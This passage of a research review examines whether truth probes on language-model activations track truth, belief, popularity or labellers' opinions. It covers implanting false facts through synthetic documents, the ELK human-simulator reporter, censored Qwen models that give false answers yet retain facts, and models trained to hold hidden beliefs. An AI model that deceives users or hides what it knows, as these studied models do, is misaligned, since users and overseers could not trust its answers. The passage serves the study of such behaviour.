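They also ran a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing. They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not trained it on. They then trained a new probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. Because the training documents included true facts, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising which claims came from artificial documents.

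| Kind of false claim | Example | Adversarial probe's result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Missed all of them |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Detected |
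| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected |

The adversarial probe's successes don't show that the model internally rejected the false claims, because, as Slocum and colleagues point out, a claim can be distinguishable without being disbelieved. Their artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and an adversarial probe they analysed appeared to depend partly on how normal a statement seemed. For most of the recent and plausible false claims, they found no direction that separated them from genuine knowledge. These failures are also worrying, because disinformation usually consists of such claims.

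The model's behaviour matched the standard probe's results. It used the false claims when it wrote code and made estimates, and it defended most of them in a debate against another model. Its behaviour changed only slightly when it was told that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles.

These results rule out the most optimistic view, that the signal tracks truth regardless of what the model has read, but they don't show that it merely follows popularity. A person who had read thousands of apparently independent articles about Roman concrete would have good reason to believe them. The gravity claim also came with 40,000 documents but was much harder to implant, so the number of documents isn't all that matters. But the original training text contains an enormous amount of correct physics, so the false documents may have remained a small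 minority. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research in which models resolved conflicts in their training data by favouring either more frequent claims or sources that looked trustworthy, and both could be happening here.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, ran a similar experiment with claims about people. They trained separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 documents. The sets described the same tasks and settings but gave different main reasons why most people use AI chatbots: to help others, to exploit others, to pursue legitimate self-interest, or simply to finish the task.

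The researchers fitted a truth direction to the original model, using only statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary and the negations of those statements. They then applied it unchanged to the four copies. In each copy, the claims from its own documents scored as more true than the competing claims, and the result held when the researchers negated the claims. At most one of the four accounts can be right about the main motive, so in at least three copies the direction gave a false account the higher score.

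The question of why people use chatbots is closer to a political dispute than the question of where Paris is. But each copy of the model was trained on documents supporting only one side, whereas training text about a real dispute includes claims, rebuttals and evidence. The experiment shows that one-sided repetition can change the signal, but it didn't test what happens when a popular falsehood appears alongside less common but better-supported corrections.

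### Truth, belief and common opinion

A probe could be tracking whether a claim is true, whether the model currently treats it as true, or whether people commonly assert it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found cases that separate these possibilities. They asked models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it states her birthplace correctly when asked separately. They collected wrong answers of this kind and let the model continue writing to see whether it would retract them.

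The three models they tested, with 7 to 8 billion weights, rarely did. The highest rate was 26 percent of wrong answers, for Llama 3.1 8B on questions like the one about New York, and the lowest was 1.5 percent.

They then trained truth probes on correct and incorrect answers to ordinary trivia and science questions, and applied them to the activations at the end of the models' own answers. The probes were poor at identifying which of these answers were correct, but much better at predicting which the models would retract. When a probe classified an answer as correct, the model usually did not retract it, even if it was wrong.

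Steering confirmed the connection. Pushing the activation towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70 percent of their answers in a test set that included both correct and wrong ones. Pushing it towards "correct" reduced retractions almost to zero. Yang and Jia therefore call the signal the model's momentary belief, which can differ from the truth and from what the model outputs when asked about the same fact in another way.

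Common opinion doesn't explain these results well either. People don't generally claim that Hillary Clinton was born in New York City, though many texts connect her with New York, which she represented in the Senate. The probe seems to track whether the model is currently committed to the answer.

| Claim | True? | Model's behaviour | Popular in its training text? | What the probe indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
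| Plausible falsehood from artificial documents | No | Uses and defends it | Yes, in the new documents | Mostly true |
| Model's own wrong answer that it doesn't retract | No | Stands by it | Often not | Tends towards true |
| Historical belief stated in role-play | No | Usually gives it up when challenged | Rarely, as a current claim | Nearer to false |
| TruthfulQA misconception | No | Often repeats it | Probably | False, after training on similar myths |

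In the first three rows, the probe matches the model's behaviour more closely than it matches truth or popularity. The last row is the exception because the model often repeats the myth while the probe marks it as false. But that is the only row where the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same kind, so it is the weakest evidence of what a standard truth probe detects.

If standard probes mainly detect what a model believes, they may still not separate what is true from what is widely said, because the model forms its beliefs from text. A probe could detect a belief accurately, but that belief would be a useful guide to a contested topic only to the extent that it was based on evidence.

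### A probe that predicts its labellers

A fourth possibility is that a probe learns what its human labellers would say, because they decide which training statements count as true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed this worry in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, the picture may still look fine, even though the system must have represented the theft to predict the picture correctly.

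The owners want the system to report what has really happened, so they train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple situations in which people can be sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. One, a direct translator, converts the system's own information about the diamond into an answer. The other, a human simulator, gives the answer that a person who saw the video would give. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owners most need an accurate report.

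Mistakes by the labellers make this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and get 20 wrong because the video misled them. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only the 980 correct ones, so training that rewards agreement with the labels favours the human simulator. Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't help, because they keep making the same kind of mistake.

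A linear probe is too simple to work out human opinions by itself, but it could find them if the model already represents them. The model probably does, because predicting text requires predicting what people will say. Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with Alice is a small example, since the CCS probes picked up her random verdicts.

The labellers' view can differ from popular opinion. If doctors labelled medical claims, a probe that predicted their labels would mark the claim that vaccines cause autism as false, however many people believed it. Such a probe could be useful, but it would give the developer little beyond the doctors' judgment. It would also give the wrong answer wherever the doctors did, even if the model's training data contained enough evidence to reach the right one.

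Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a strategy for keeping a reporter from becoming a human simulator, which answers with what people would believe. A human simulator has to do much of the same computation as a model that predicts human behaviour, so developers could look for similarities between the two and train the reporter not to be useful for predicting what people will believe. But people are right about most things, so an honest reporter is also useful for predicting their beliefs. On uncontroversial facts, this penalty would count against honest answers too, so it could work only where the truth differs from what people believe.

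### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive test would start with equal numbers of popular truths, unpopular truths, popular falsehoods and unpopular falsehoods. Researchers would use a model whose training text is public, so that they could measure each claim's popularity by counting how often it is asserted and denied in that text. Half the statements in each group would be denials, and the researchers would adjust the set until simple features such as negation and length no longer predicted the labels.

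From the average probe score *s* in each group, they could calculate separate effects of truth and popularity:

$$E_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{TP} - s_{FP}) + (s_{TU} - s_{FU})\right]$$

$$E_{\text{pop}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{TP} - s_{TU}) + (s_{FP} - s_{FU})\right]$$

The first letter of each subscript stands for true or false and the second for popular or unpopular. Subtracting one effect from the other gives a simple result:

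$$E_{\text{truth}} - E_{\text{pop}} = s_{TU} - s_{FP}$$

Truth affects a probe's score more than popularity does exactly when unpopular truths score higher on average than popular falsehoods. Suppose the average scores are 0.9 for popular truths, 0.6 for unpopular truths, 0.5 for popular falsehoods and 0.2 for unpopular falsehoods. Truth then raises the score by 0.4 on average and popularity raises it by 0.3. The difference, 0.1, is also the gap between unpopular truths and popular falsehoods. This probe's score contains information about truth, but a falsehood much more popular than the ones in the test could still score above an obscure truth.

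The probe's training data determines what the test can show. A probe trained only on popular truths and unpopular falsehoods could learn to detect either truth or popularity, so its scores on unpopular truths and popular falsehoods would show which one standard probes tend to pick up. A probe trained on all four groups, and tested on subjects absent from its training data, would show whether the model has any direction that tracks truth regardless of popularity. If it does, developers could use that direction even if standard probes had missed it.

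A test should also include statements that the model's training gives it no basis for classing as true or false, such as claims about people who don't exist. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* introduced datasets with a third label for such statements and a probe with three possible outputs. Without the third label, a low score for an unpopular truth might only mean that the model had never come across the subject.

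Counting claims in existing text can't fully separate a claim's popularity from the quality of its evidence, because well-supported claims also tend to be repeated more. To separate the two, researchers could adapt the method of training on artificial documents. They could invent a town where people dispute whether the reservoir made residents ill, and train one copy of a model on 900 posts asserting that it did and 100 laboratory and hospital reports whose figures show that it didn't. A second copy would be trained on 100 such posts and 900 reports. If the probe classified the claim as true in the first copy and false in the second, the signal would be tracking popularity. If it classified the claim as false in both, the reports would have had more influence than the number of documents on each side. A third copy would be trained on 900 posts and 100 documents that looked like official reports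 but contained no figures. This would test whether the model had responded to the evidence or only to the official style.

Researchers need a separate test for the worry about labellers. They could ask ordinary people to label several hundred claims that measurements have settled, including some that most people get wrong, and fit a probe to those labels without correcting them. They would then apply the probe to new claims that people usually get wrong. If its scores matched the measurements, the probe would have recovered information that its labellers lacked. If they matched people's usual answers, it would have learned to predict the labellers.

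## What do models hold internally about politically disputed claims?

The third step of the argument for less caution is that the truth signal still works on contested topics. Few studies test this, and apparently no published study has trained a probe on uncontroversial facts, applied it to disputed political claims, and checked its scores against the evidence. The closest studies either fit a direction to claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, or apply an ordinary truth probe to disputed claims without settling which are true.

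Conspiracy theories and health misinformation have received even less attention. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) used questionnaires to measure conspiracy beliefs in language models. The models moderately agreed with general ideas, such as that the truth is hidden from the public, and tended to reject beliefs about UFOs. But questionnaire answers are output, so they don't show whether the models' activations contain anything different.

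### Claims judged by fact-checkers

*Latent Fact-Checking* (Barcelos, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of fact-checked claims. LIAR contains short political statements rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. FACTors and AVeriTeC draw on dozens of fact-checking organisations and cover politics, health, science and other subjects. The study doesn't report results for health claims separately, so it can't show how well the method would work on claims about vaccines.

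The researchers gave a model each claim twice, followed once by the verdict "True" and once by the verdict "False", and subtracted the average activations. Because both versions contained the same claim, its subject and length could not affect the direction. They then measured where each claim, now without a verdict, fell along this direction. A small neural network learned from 200 labelled claims how to turn that position into a judgment. They tested it on 100 other claims from each collection, using 11 models with between 270 million and 12 billion weights. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the accuracies were:

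| Model | LIAR, asked directly | LIAR, internal direction | AVeriTeC, asked directly | AVeriTeC, internal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 48% | 65% | 54% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 54% | 63% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63% | 69% | 70% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 65% | 72% | 69% |

On LIAR, larger models gave better answers, but their internal directions were no more accurate. The smallest Gemma's direction scored 65 percent, the same as that of a model with 44 times as many weights, although such a small model can't hold much information about American politics. The classifier may partly have learned which subjects and phrasings tend to go with false claims. GPT-2's score on TruthfulQA raised the same suspicion.

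The direction's advantage over the model's own answers also disappeared in the largest Gemma. It persisted on FACTors, where the direction scored 77 percent and the model's answers 68 percent, but with only 100 test claims, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

Barcelos and colleagues attribute the weaker results on AVeriTeC to its labels, which depend on evidence from the web. A claim can sound plausible but be refuted by a document that the model never processed. Many political claims are like this, and a probe can't recover a fact that the model doesn't contain.

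The labels are also a problem. PolitiFact uses six ratings, and the researchers counted "half true" as true and "barely true" as false, so two claims that differ only slightly can get opposite labels.

Directions transferred fairly well between LIAR and FACTors, losing 5 to 10 percent of their accuracy, so a score of 70 percent would fall to between 63 and 67. Directions from AVeriTeC lost up to 20 percent on FACTors. This suggests the datasets share some signal, but it is weak. Even on the dataset a direction came from, an assistant that used it to decide which political claims to state as fact would be wrong about three times in ten.

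### The same claim under different personas

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, came closer to the test that the third step needs. They assembled 9,192 statements based on uncontroversial Wikipedia articles, pairing each true statement with a slightly altered false one, such as one that called *2001: A Space Odyssey* a romantic comedy. They then trained truth probes on most of the statements. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were 94 to 99 percent accurate on articles not used in training.

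They then applied the same probes to 360 statements on 12 disputed topics, including climate change, the COVID-19 pandemic and election integrity. A language model predicted that liberals would endorse half of the statements and conservatives the other half. These predictions don't indicate whether the statements are true. The prompt either contained no persona or told the model being tested to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

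With no persona, a logistic regression probe gave the median liberal-side statement an 86 percent probability of being true. With the same statements and probe, the liberal persona raised this to 98 percent and the conservative persona lowered it to well below 50 percent. Conservative-side statements also scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one. The researchers repeated the test on seven more models with up to 70 billion weights, and only one statistically significant shift went in the unexpected direction.

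Probes remained highly accurate on the Wikipedia statements under both personas, except that the accuracy of one type fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative persona. A developer who tested a probe only on plain facts would therefore see little sign of the problem.

Even when the model played a conservative, many conservative-side statements scored as untrue, and its answers rarely denied that climate change is real. Personas may change how the model treats well-established facts less than how it treats other disputed claims, but the study has no evidence-based labels to confirm this.

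An assistant normally answers without a partisan persona, so the probe scores without one are the most relevant. The probes classified most liberal-side statements as true, and Llama's own answers also tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones. Some or all of those classifications may be correct. But a probe that matches the model's answers provides no evidence that the model contains better information than it outputs.

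When a model's activations and answers do differ, the activations may hold something other than truth. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) steered a base model and its post-trained version along political directions. A partisan score computed from the activations shifted identically in both. The base model began making progressive claims about the Hyde Amendment, which restricts federal funding for abortions, while the post-trained model's text remained balanced. In that case, the post-trained model's activations contained a political lean that its answers didn't express. Making answers follow the activations more closely could therefore make an assistant more partisan.

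### Truthfulness data and political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that training on truthfulness data alone can produce a political lean. They studied reward models, which score text in place of human raters during post-training. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model family, to score true statements high and false ones low. The four training datasets were TruthfulQA, science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, and simple facts written by language models.

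They then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, meant to be similar in length and style. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set. The lean was usually greater in larger models.

One possible cause of the lean is political content in the training data. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other datasets, and the lean remained after they removed it. Another possible cause is style, since false statements and right-leaning statements might both, for example, contain more negations. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a simple model that used only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts but not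 on the other three datasets, so style probably explains only part of the result.

The left-leaning statements might also have been true more often. In that case the lean should be strongest on topics that evidence has largely settled. Fulay and colleagues' regression separates an overall lean from an adjustment for each topic, and adding the two gives the score for right-leaning statements minus the score for left-leaning ones:

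| Topic | Right minus left |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The lean on climate change, where the scientific evidence is strong, is less than a third of the lean on labour unions, where much of the dispute concerns values. Greater accuracy therefore probably does not fully explain the lean. Fulay and colleagues do not determine the cause. The models may have learned in their original training which political views tend to appear alongside scientific or encyclopedic writing, and GPT-3.5 may also have worded one side's statements more agreeably.

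No direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later evidence comes from the persona study, in which truth probes trained on uncontroversial facts also gave higher scores to liberal-side statements when the prompt contained no persona. That study used newer models and a different method, so the lean is probably not limited to Pythia. However, both studies used political statements generated by language models, which could have biased both results in the same way.

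### Models trained to censor

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny facts about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested whether such models can detect their own false answers, using Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Both often give false answers but occasionally give correct ones, which suggests that they still contain the facts.

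The test has 90 questions on 12 censored topics, chosen because Qwen3-32B tended to answer them inaccurately. The reference facts came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which answered each question 20 times. The researchers kept a fact if it appeared at least three times and a Google model confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts.

They counted an answer as truthful if it included more than half of the reference facts, contradicted none and scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty; they counted it as untruthful if it included at most half of the facts and scored at most 50. They excluded answers that met neither definition. Other criteria gave similar results.

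They graded each detection method by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on truthful answers and its accuracy on untruthful ones. A method that called every answer false would get 100 percent on the untruthful answers and 0 percent on the truthful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. The methods compared as follows:

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
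| The model judges its answer as if another model had written it | Close to GPT-4.1-mini | Close to GPT-4.1-mini |
| The model says whether its own last answer was inaccurate | Effective, but with more false alarms | Poor, with more admissions after truthful answers than after untruthful ones |
| Probe trained on unrelated statements | Less accurate than the model's judgment of "another" model | About as accurate as that judgment |

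This is good evidence that training a model to give false answers can leave accurate information in place. But the models could use that information in their output when asked whether an answer was accurate, so a developer could get the same benefit by asking the model instead of using a probe. The probe's main advantage is that it takes less compute to run.

It is less clear what the probe detected. Casademunt and colleagues trained it on 306 pairs. Each pair repeated one sentence, such as one naming the blue whale as the largest mammal, after an instruction to be accurate and after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe therefore learned how activations change when the model is supposed to be inaccurate. It may recognise censored answers by a similar change, without any comparison between the answers and stored facts. The researchers also chose the layer and the wording of the instructions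 partly by testing them on ten other questions about the censored topics, so the probe wasn't tested on entirely new topics.

GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reference facts and was also the uncensored judge. If it had a fact about Chinese politics wrong, the test would treat the error as true. The study therefore measures whether censored models can recognise departures from GPT-4.1-mini's account. That account is probably accurate on events as well documented as the Tiananmen protests, but may be less accurate on obscure ones.

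Other research gives mixed support. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts and found that the probes also detected falsehoods about politically sensitive topics in open models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports research on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Its activation probes worked better in more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but they performed much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Like these hidden beliefs, censorship comes from training, so success with two Qwen3 models doesn't guarantee success with others.

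### Falsehoods in the training text

The Qwen3 models probably learned accurate accounts first and learned to suppress them later. Governments can also influence models earlier, through the text they learn from. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents six studies of this influence.

Researchers searched CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, for phrases from media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material 3 to 10 percent of the time, so they had probably been trained on it.

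To test whether state-scripted news changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

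They then asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and rated the Chinese one as more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. If language made no difference, the figure would be at most about half. In an audit of 37 countries, each with one dominant language, prompts in the local language produced answers more favourable to the government than English prompts did where the media were less free. There was little difference where the media were freer.

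The audit found a correlation, and countries with little media freedom differ from others in many ways. The Llama experiment makes it more plausible that state media plays a causal role. But all six studies examined training text and answers, not activations, and a favourable answer isn't necessarily false.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much state media is in FineWeb, another public collection, by matching web addresses. State media made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025. Within that share, government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, with the latest jump mainly due to independent broadcasters blocking web crawlers. These figures apply the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, but the 2022 classification gives a similar rise, from 33 to 82 percent.

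State media accounted for 17.8 percent of pages in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian, but only 0.2 percent in Chinese. The Chinese figure is much lower than Waight and colleagues' 1.64 percent, perhaps because matching web addresses misses state-scripted text that other sites republish.

Li and colleagues also gave models state media articles as search results for questions about territorial disputes. The models' answers shifted towards the claims of whichever country had published the articles. An assistant that searches the web can therefore repeat a government's position even if its training text was balanced.

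The censorship study and the state media studies describe different problems. Suppose soldiers end a protest by shooting at the crowd, and most of a model's training text describes the shooting. Predicting memoirs, histories and news reports requires that information. If later training rewards the answer "nobody died", the model's answers to certain questions change, but much of the stored information remains. A probe or a differently worded question may still recover it.

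If most of the training text states that nobody died, the denial best predicts that text. There may then be no suppressed correct answer to find, and a probe would tend to classify the denial as true. The success with censored models is therefore weak evidence about disinformation that was widespread in a model's training text.

Timing alone doesn't determine which of these happens, since training a finished model on false documents also changed what a standard probe classified as true. Censorship training may work differently because it presumably teaches a model how to answer particular questions rather than presenting claims to it as fact.

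Most real models will have learned both accounts of such an event, in different proportions in different languages. A probe's score might then depend on the language of the claim, as the model's answers do. Researchers could test this by applying one probe to translations of the same disputed claims. If the Chinese and English versions of a claim scored differently, at least one score would be wrong.

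### Claims that are neither true nor false

On an unsettled question, the correct output for a probe would be neither "true" nor "false". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tested whether models have a separate signal for such cases. In 16 open models, it trained one probe to separate true statements from everything else, another for false statements, and another for statements that the model had no basis for classifying. It then converted their scores into probabilities:

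$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}} + e^{z_{\text{false}}} + e^{z_{\text{neither}}}}$$

Here *z* is a probe's rescaled output and *k* is one of the three labels. If the outputs are 0.2 for true, 0.1 for false and 2.0 for neither, the probabilities are about 13, 11 and 76 percent.

The study found a third signal, distinct from those for truth and falsehood. It also found that models don't represent truth and falsehood as mirror images, so a low score for "true" isn't the same as a high score for "false". Common two-way probes did not find a reliable direction that transferred between datasets, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model.

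The method can also return a set of labels that includes the correct one at a chosen rate, such as at least 90 percent of the time. A set containing both "true" and "false" indicates uncertainty, a set containing only "neither" indicates that the model lacks a basis for judging, and an empty set means the statement is too unusual to classify. But the chosen rate holds only for new statements that resemble those used to set up the method, and disputed political claims may not resemble them.

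The "neither" statements in the study contain invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model has no information about Staakess, but it may have a lot of conflicting information about what caused the Bronze Age collapse. The study's definition puts both in the same category, but its experiments don't show whether the model's activations are similar for both. The third signal might indicate that a name is unfamiliar, in which case it would not detect a well-known controversy.

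Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, give some reason to think that familiarity affects how stably models represent truth. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with some of the "neither true nor false" statements relabelled as true. The activations stayed the same, so any change came from the new labels. Relabelling statements about invented names changed up to 40 percent of the probe's truth judgments, with the largest effect on word definitions. Relabelling statements about well-known fiction, such as the location of SpongeBob's Bikini Bottom, changed at most 8.2 percent.

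Labels for uncertain material can therefore change how a probe classifies statements that nobody disputes. If a developer labelled an unsettled claim about a new virus as true because a health agency had endorsed it, the probe could classify other medical claims differently too. The risk would probably be greater for claims about unfamiliar people, places or drugs than for old controversies that many texts discuss. Dies and colleagues did not test either kind of disputed claim. Until someone does, a developer who has to label unsettled claims could retrain the probe with those labels reversed and distrust any score that changes.

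## Do models know when they are likely to be wrong, and hold back then?

The fifth step of the argument for less caution is that developers know the chance of error well enough to set a policy. Models could help by giving, with each answer, a probability that it is right. An assistant could then answer the vaccine question directly if the probability was high and hold back if it was low. This works only if the probabilities match how often the answers are right, and if the assistant does hold back when they are low.

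### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

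Here *n* is the number of answers, *n*_b the number in bin *b*, and the two barred terms are the average confidence and the share of right answers in that bin. The Brier score works answer by answer. It averages the squared difference between the confidence *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and gets 70 right. All the answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81)/100 = 0.25. If the model had stated 70 percent confidence each time, the ECE would have been zero and the Brier score 0.21.

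No other single number would have given a lower Brier score, so exaggerating confidence would not improve it. The score is still 0.21 because the 30 wrong answers have the same confidence as the 70 right ones. An assistant using these probabilities could only give all 100 answers or none of them, even though the ECE is perfect. Researchers therefore need a measure of ranking, such as AUROC, alongside ECE.

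Good calibration on average can also hide bad calibration on one kind of question. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at 90 percent confidence, getting 864 of 900 ordinary questions right but only 36 of 100 questions about popular misconceptions. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent, the same as its confidence, so its ECE is zero. On the misconceptions alone, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 54 percentage points. Real gaps can be almost as large. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a method for OpenAI's GPT-4o whose ECE was 0.006 on trivia and 0.412 on TruthfulQA's misconceptions, though its settings differed between the two.

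### P(True) and the effect of post-training

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), a model's own probability that a proposed answer is correct, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compute the probability from the scores ℓ that the model gives to the words "True" and "False" as its next token:

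$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma(z), \qquad z = \ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}}$$

Scores of 3 and 1 give σ(2), or 0.88. If such values prove too high on labelled answers, developers can fit two constants, α and β, and use σ(αz + β) instead of σ(z). With α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, the same answer gets 0.62. If α is positive, this changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the answers.

According to the summary in *AbstentionBench*, P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, became better calibrated as models grew, given the right prompt. But OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that post-training weakened the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, which had been close in the base model.

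Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar effect in four open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of post-training. The stage that trains on ranked pairs of answers raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

Much of this damage may be easy to repair. In Moon's models, dividing the scores by one fitted constant, called a temperature, removed nearly all of the added calibration error. A temperature above 1 makes every probability less extreme without changing how the answers rank. Models trained on human feedback had also looked miscalibrated to Kadavath and colleagues until they adjusted the temperature. Post-training therefore seems to exaggerate a model's confidence more than it destroys the information behind it. But developers have to fit the temperature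 on labelled answers, and one fitted on trivia may not work for disputed claims.

### Confidence stated in words

Chatbot users usually can't see token probabilities, so they depend on verbalized confidence, the number a model states when asked how sure it is. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. One question asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, and another for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The rest test multi-step arithmetic and spatial reasoning. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was correct.

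Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25 percent confidence would get an average Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse.

| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
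| Guessing at 25 percent | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Flash-Lite's score shows how much damage overconfidence can do. A model that was right 60 percent of the time but always stated 95 percent confidence would score 0.36, about 1.5 times as bad as the 0.24 it would get by stating 60 percent.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 82.7 percent, was not the best calibrated, which was Claude Opus 4.6. This pair is weak evidence that accuracy and calibration come apart, because their Brier scores are the same to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and Opus was underconfident on all four kinds of question. The five models that did worse than guessing are better evidence, since several of them had reasonable accuracy.

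Results were more reassuring on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. The better models tended to state 25 percent confidence, which is correct for a guess, although they picked the right option more often than that. So these models can identify at least some questions they lack the information to answer.

### The gap between internal and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence could be unreliable because the model has no good estimate of its own accuracy, or because it has one and doesn't use it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found evidence for the second explanation in three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They had each model answer each question 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activation at the end of the question,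 before the model had written anything. In one Qwen model, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's actual accuracy was 0.80.

A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the first probe's at every layer, with a cosine below 0.04. Unrelated directions are usually this close to perpendicular, so the stated confidence probably reflects little of the internal estimate. Miao and Ungar also compared groups of ten directions for each signal, in case comparing a single pair had missed a connection. The groups were almost as far apart as random ones.

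The mismatch was worse when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, as users would normally ask it to. The directions for confidence and accuracy, measured slightly differently here, were then partly opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine reached 0.26 at one layer.

Miao and Ungar used the internal estimate to correct the stated one. For each question, the first probe predicted the model's chance of success, and steering then pushed the model towards stating that number. They tested this on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In percentage points, the ECE changed as follows:

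| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The error fell to between a third and a tenth of its original size. This supports the fourth step of the argument for less caution, because developers could make the output follow a more accurate internal signal. They might not need steering, since they could show users the probe's estimate directly.

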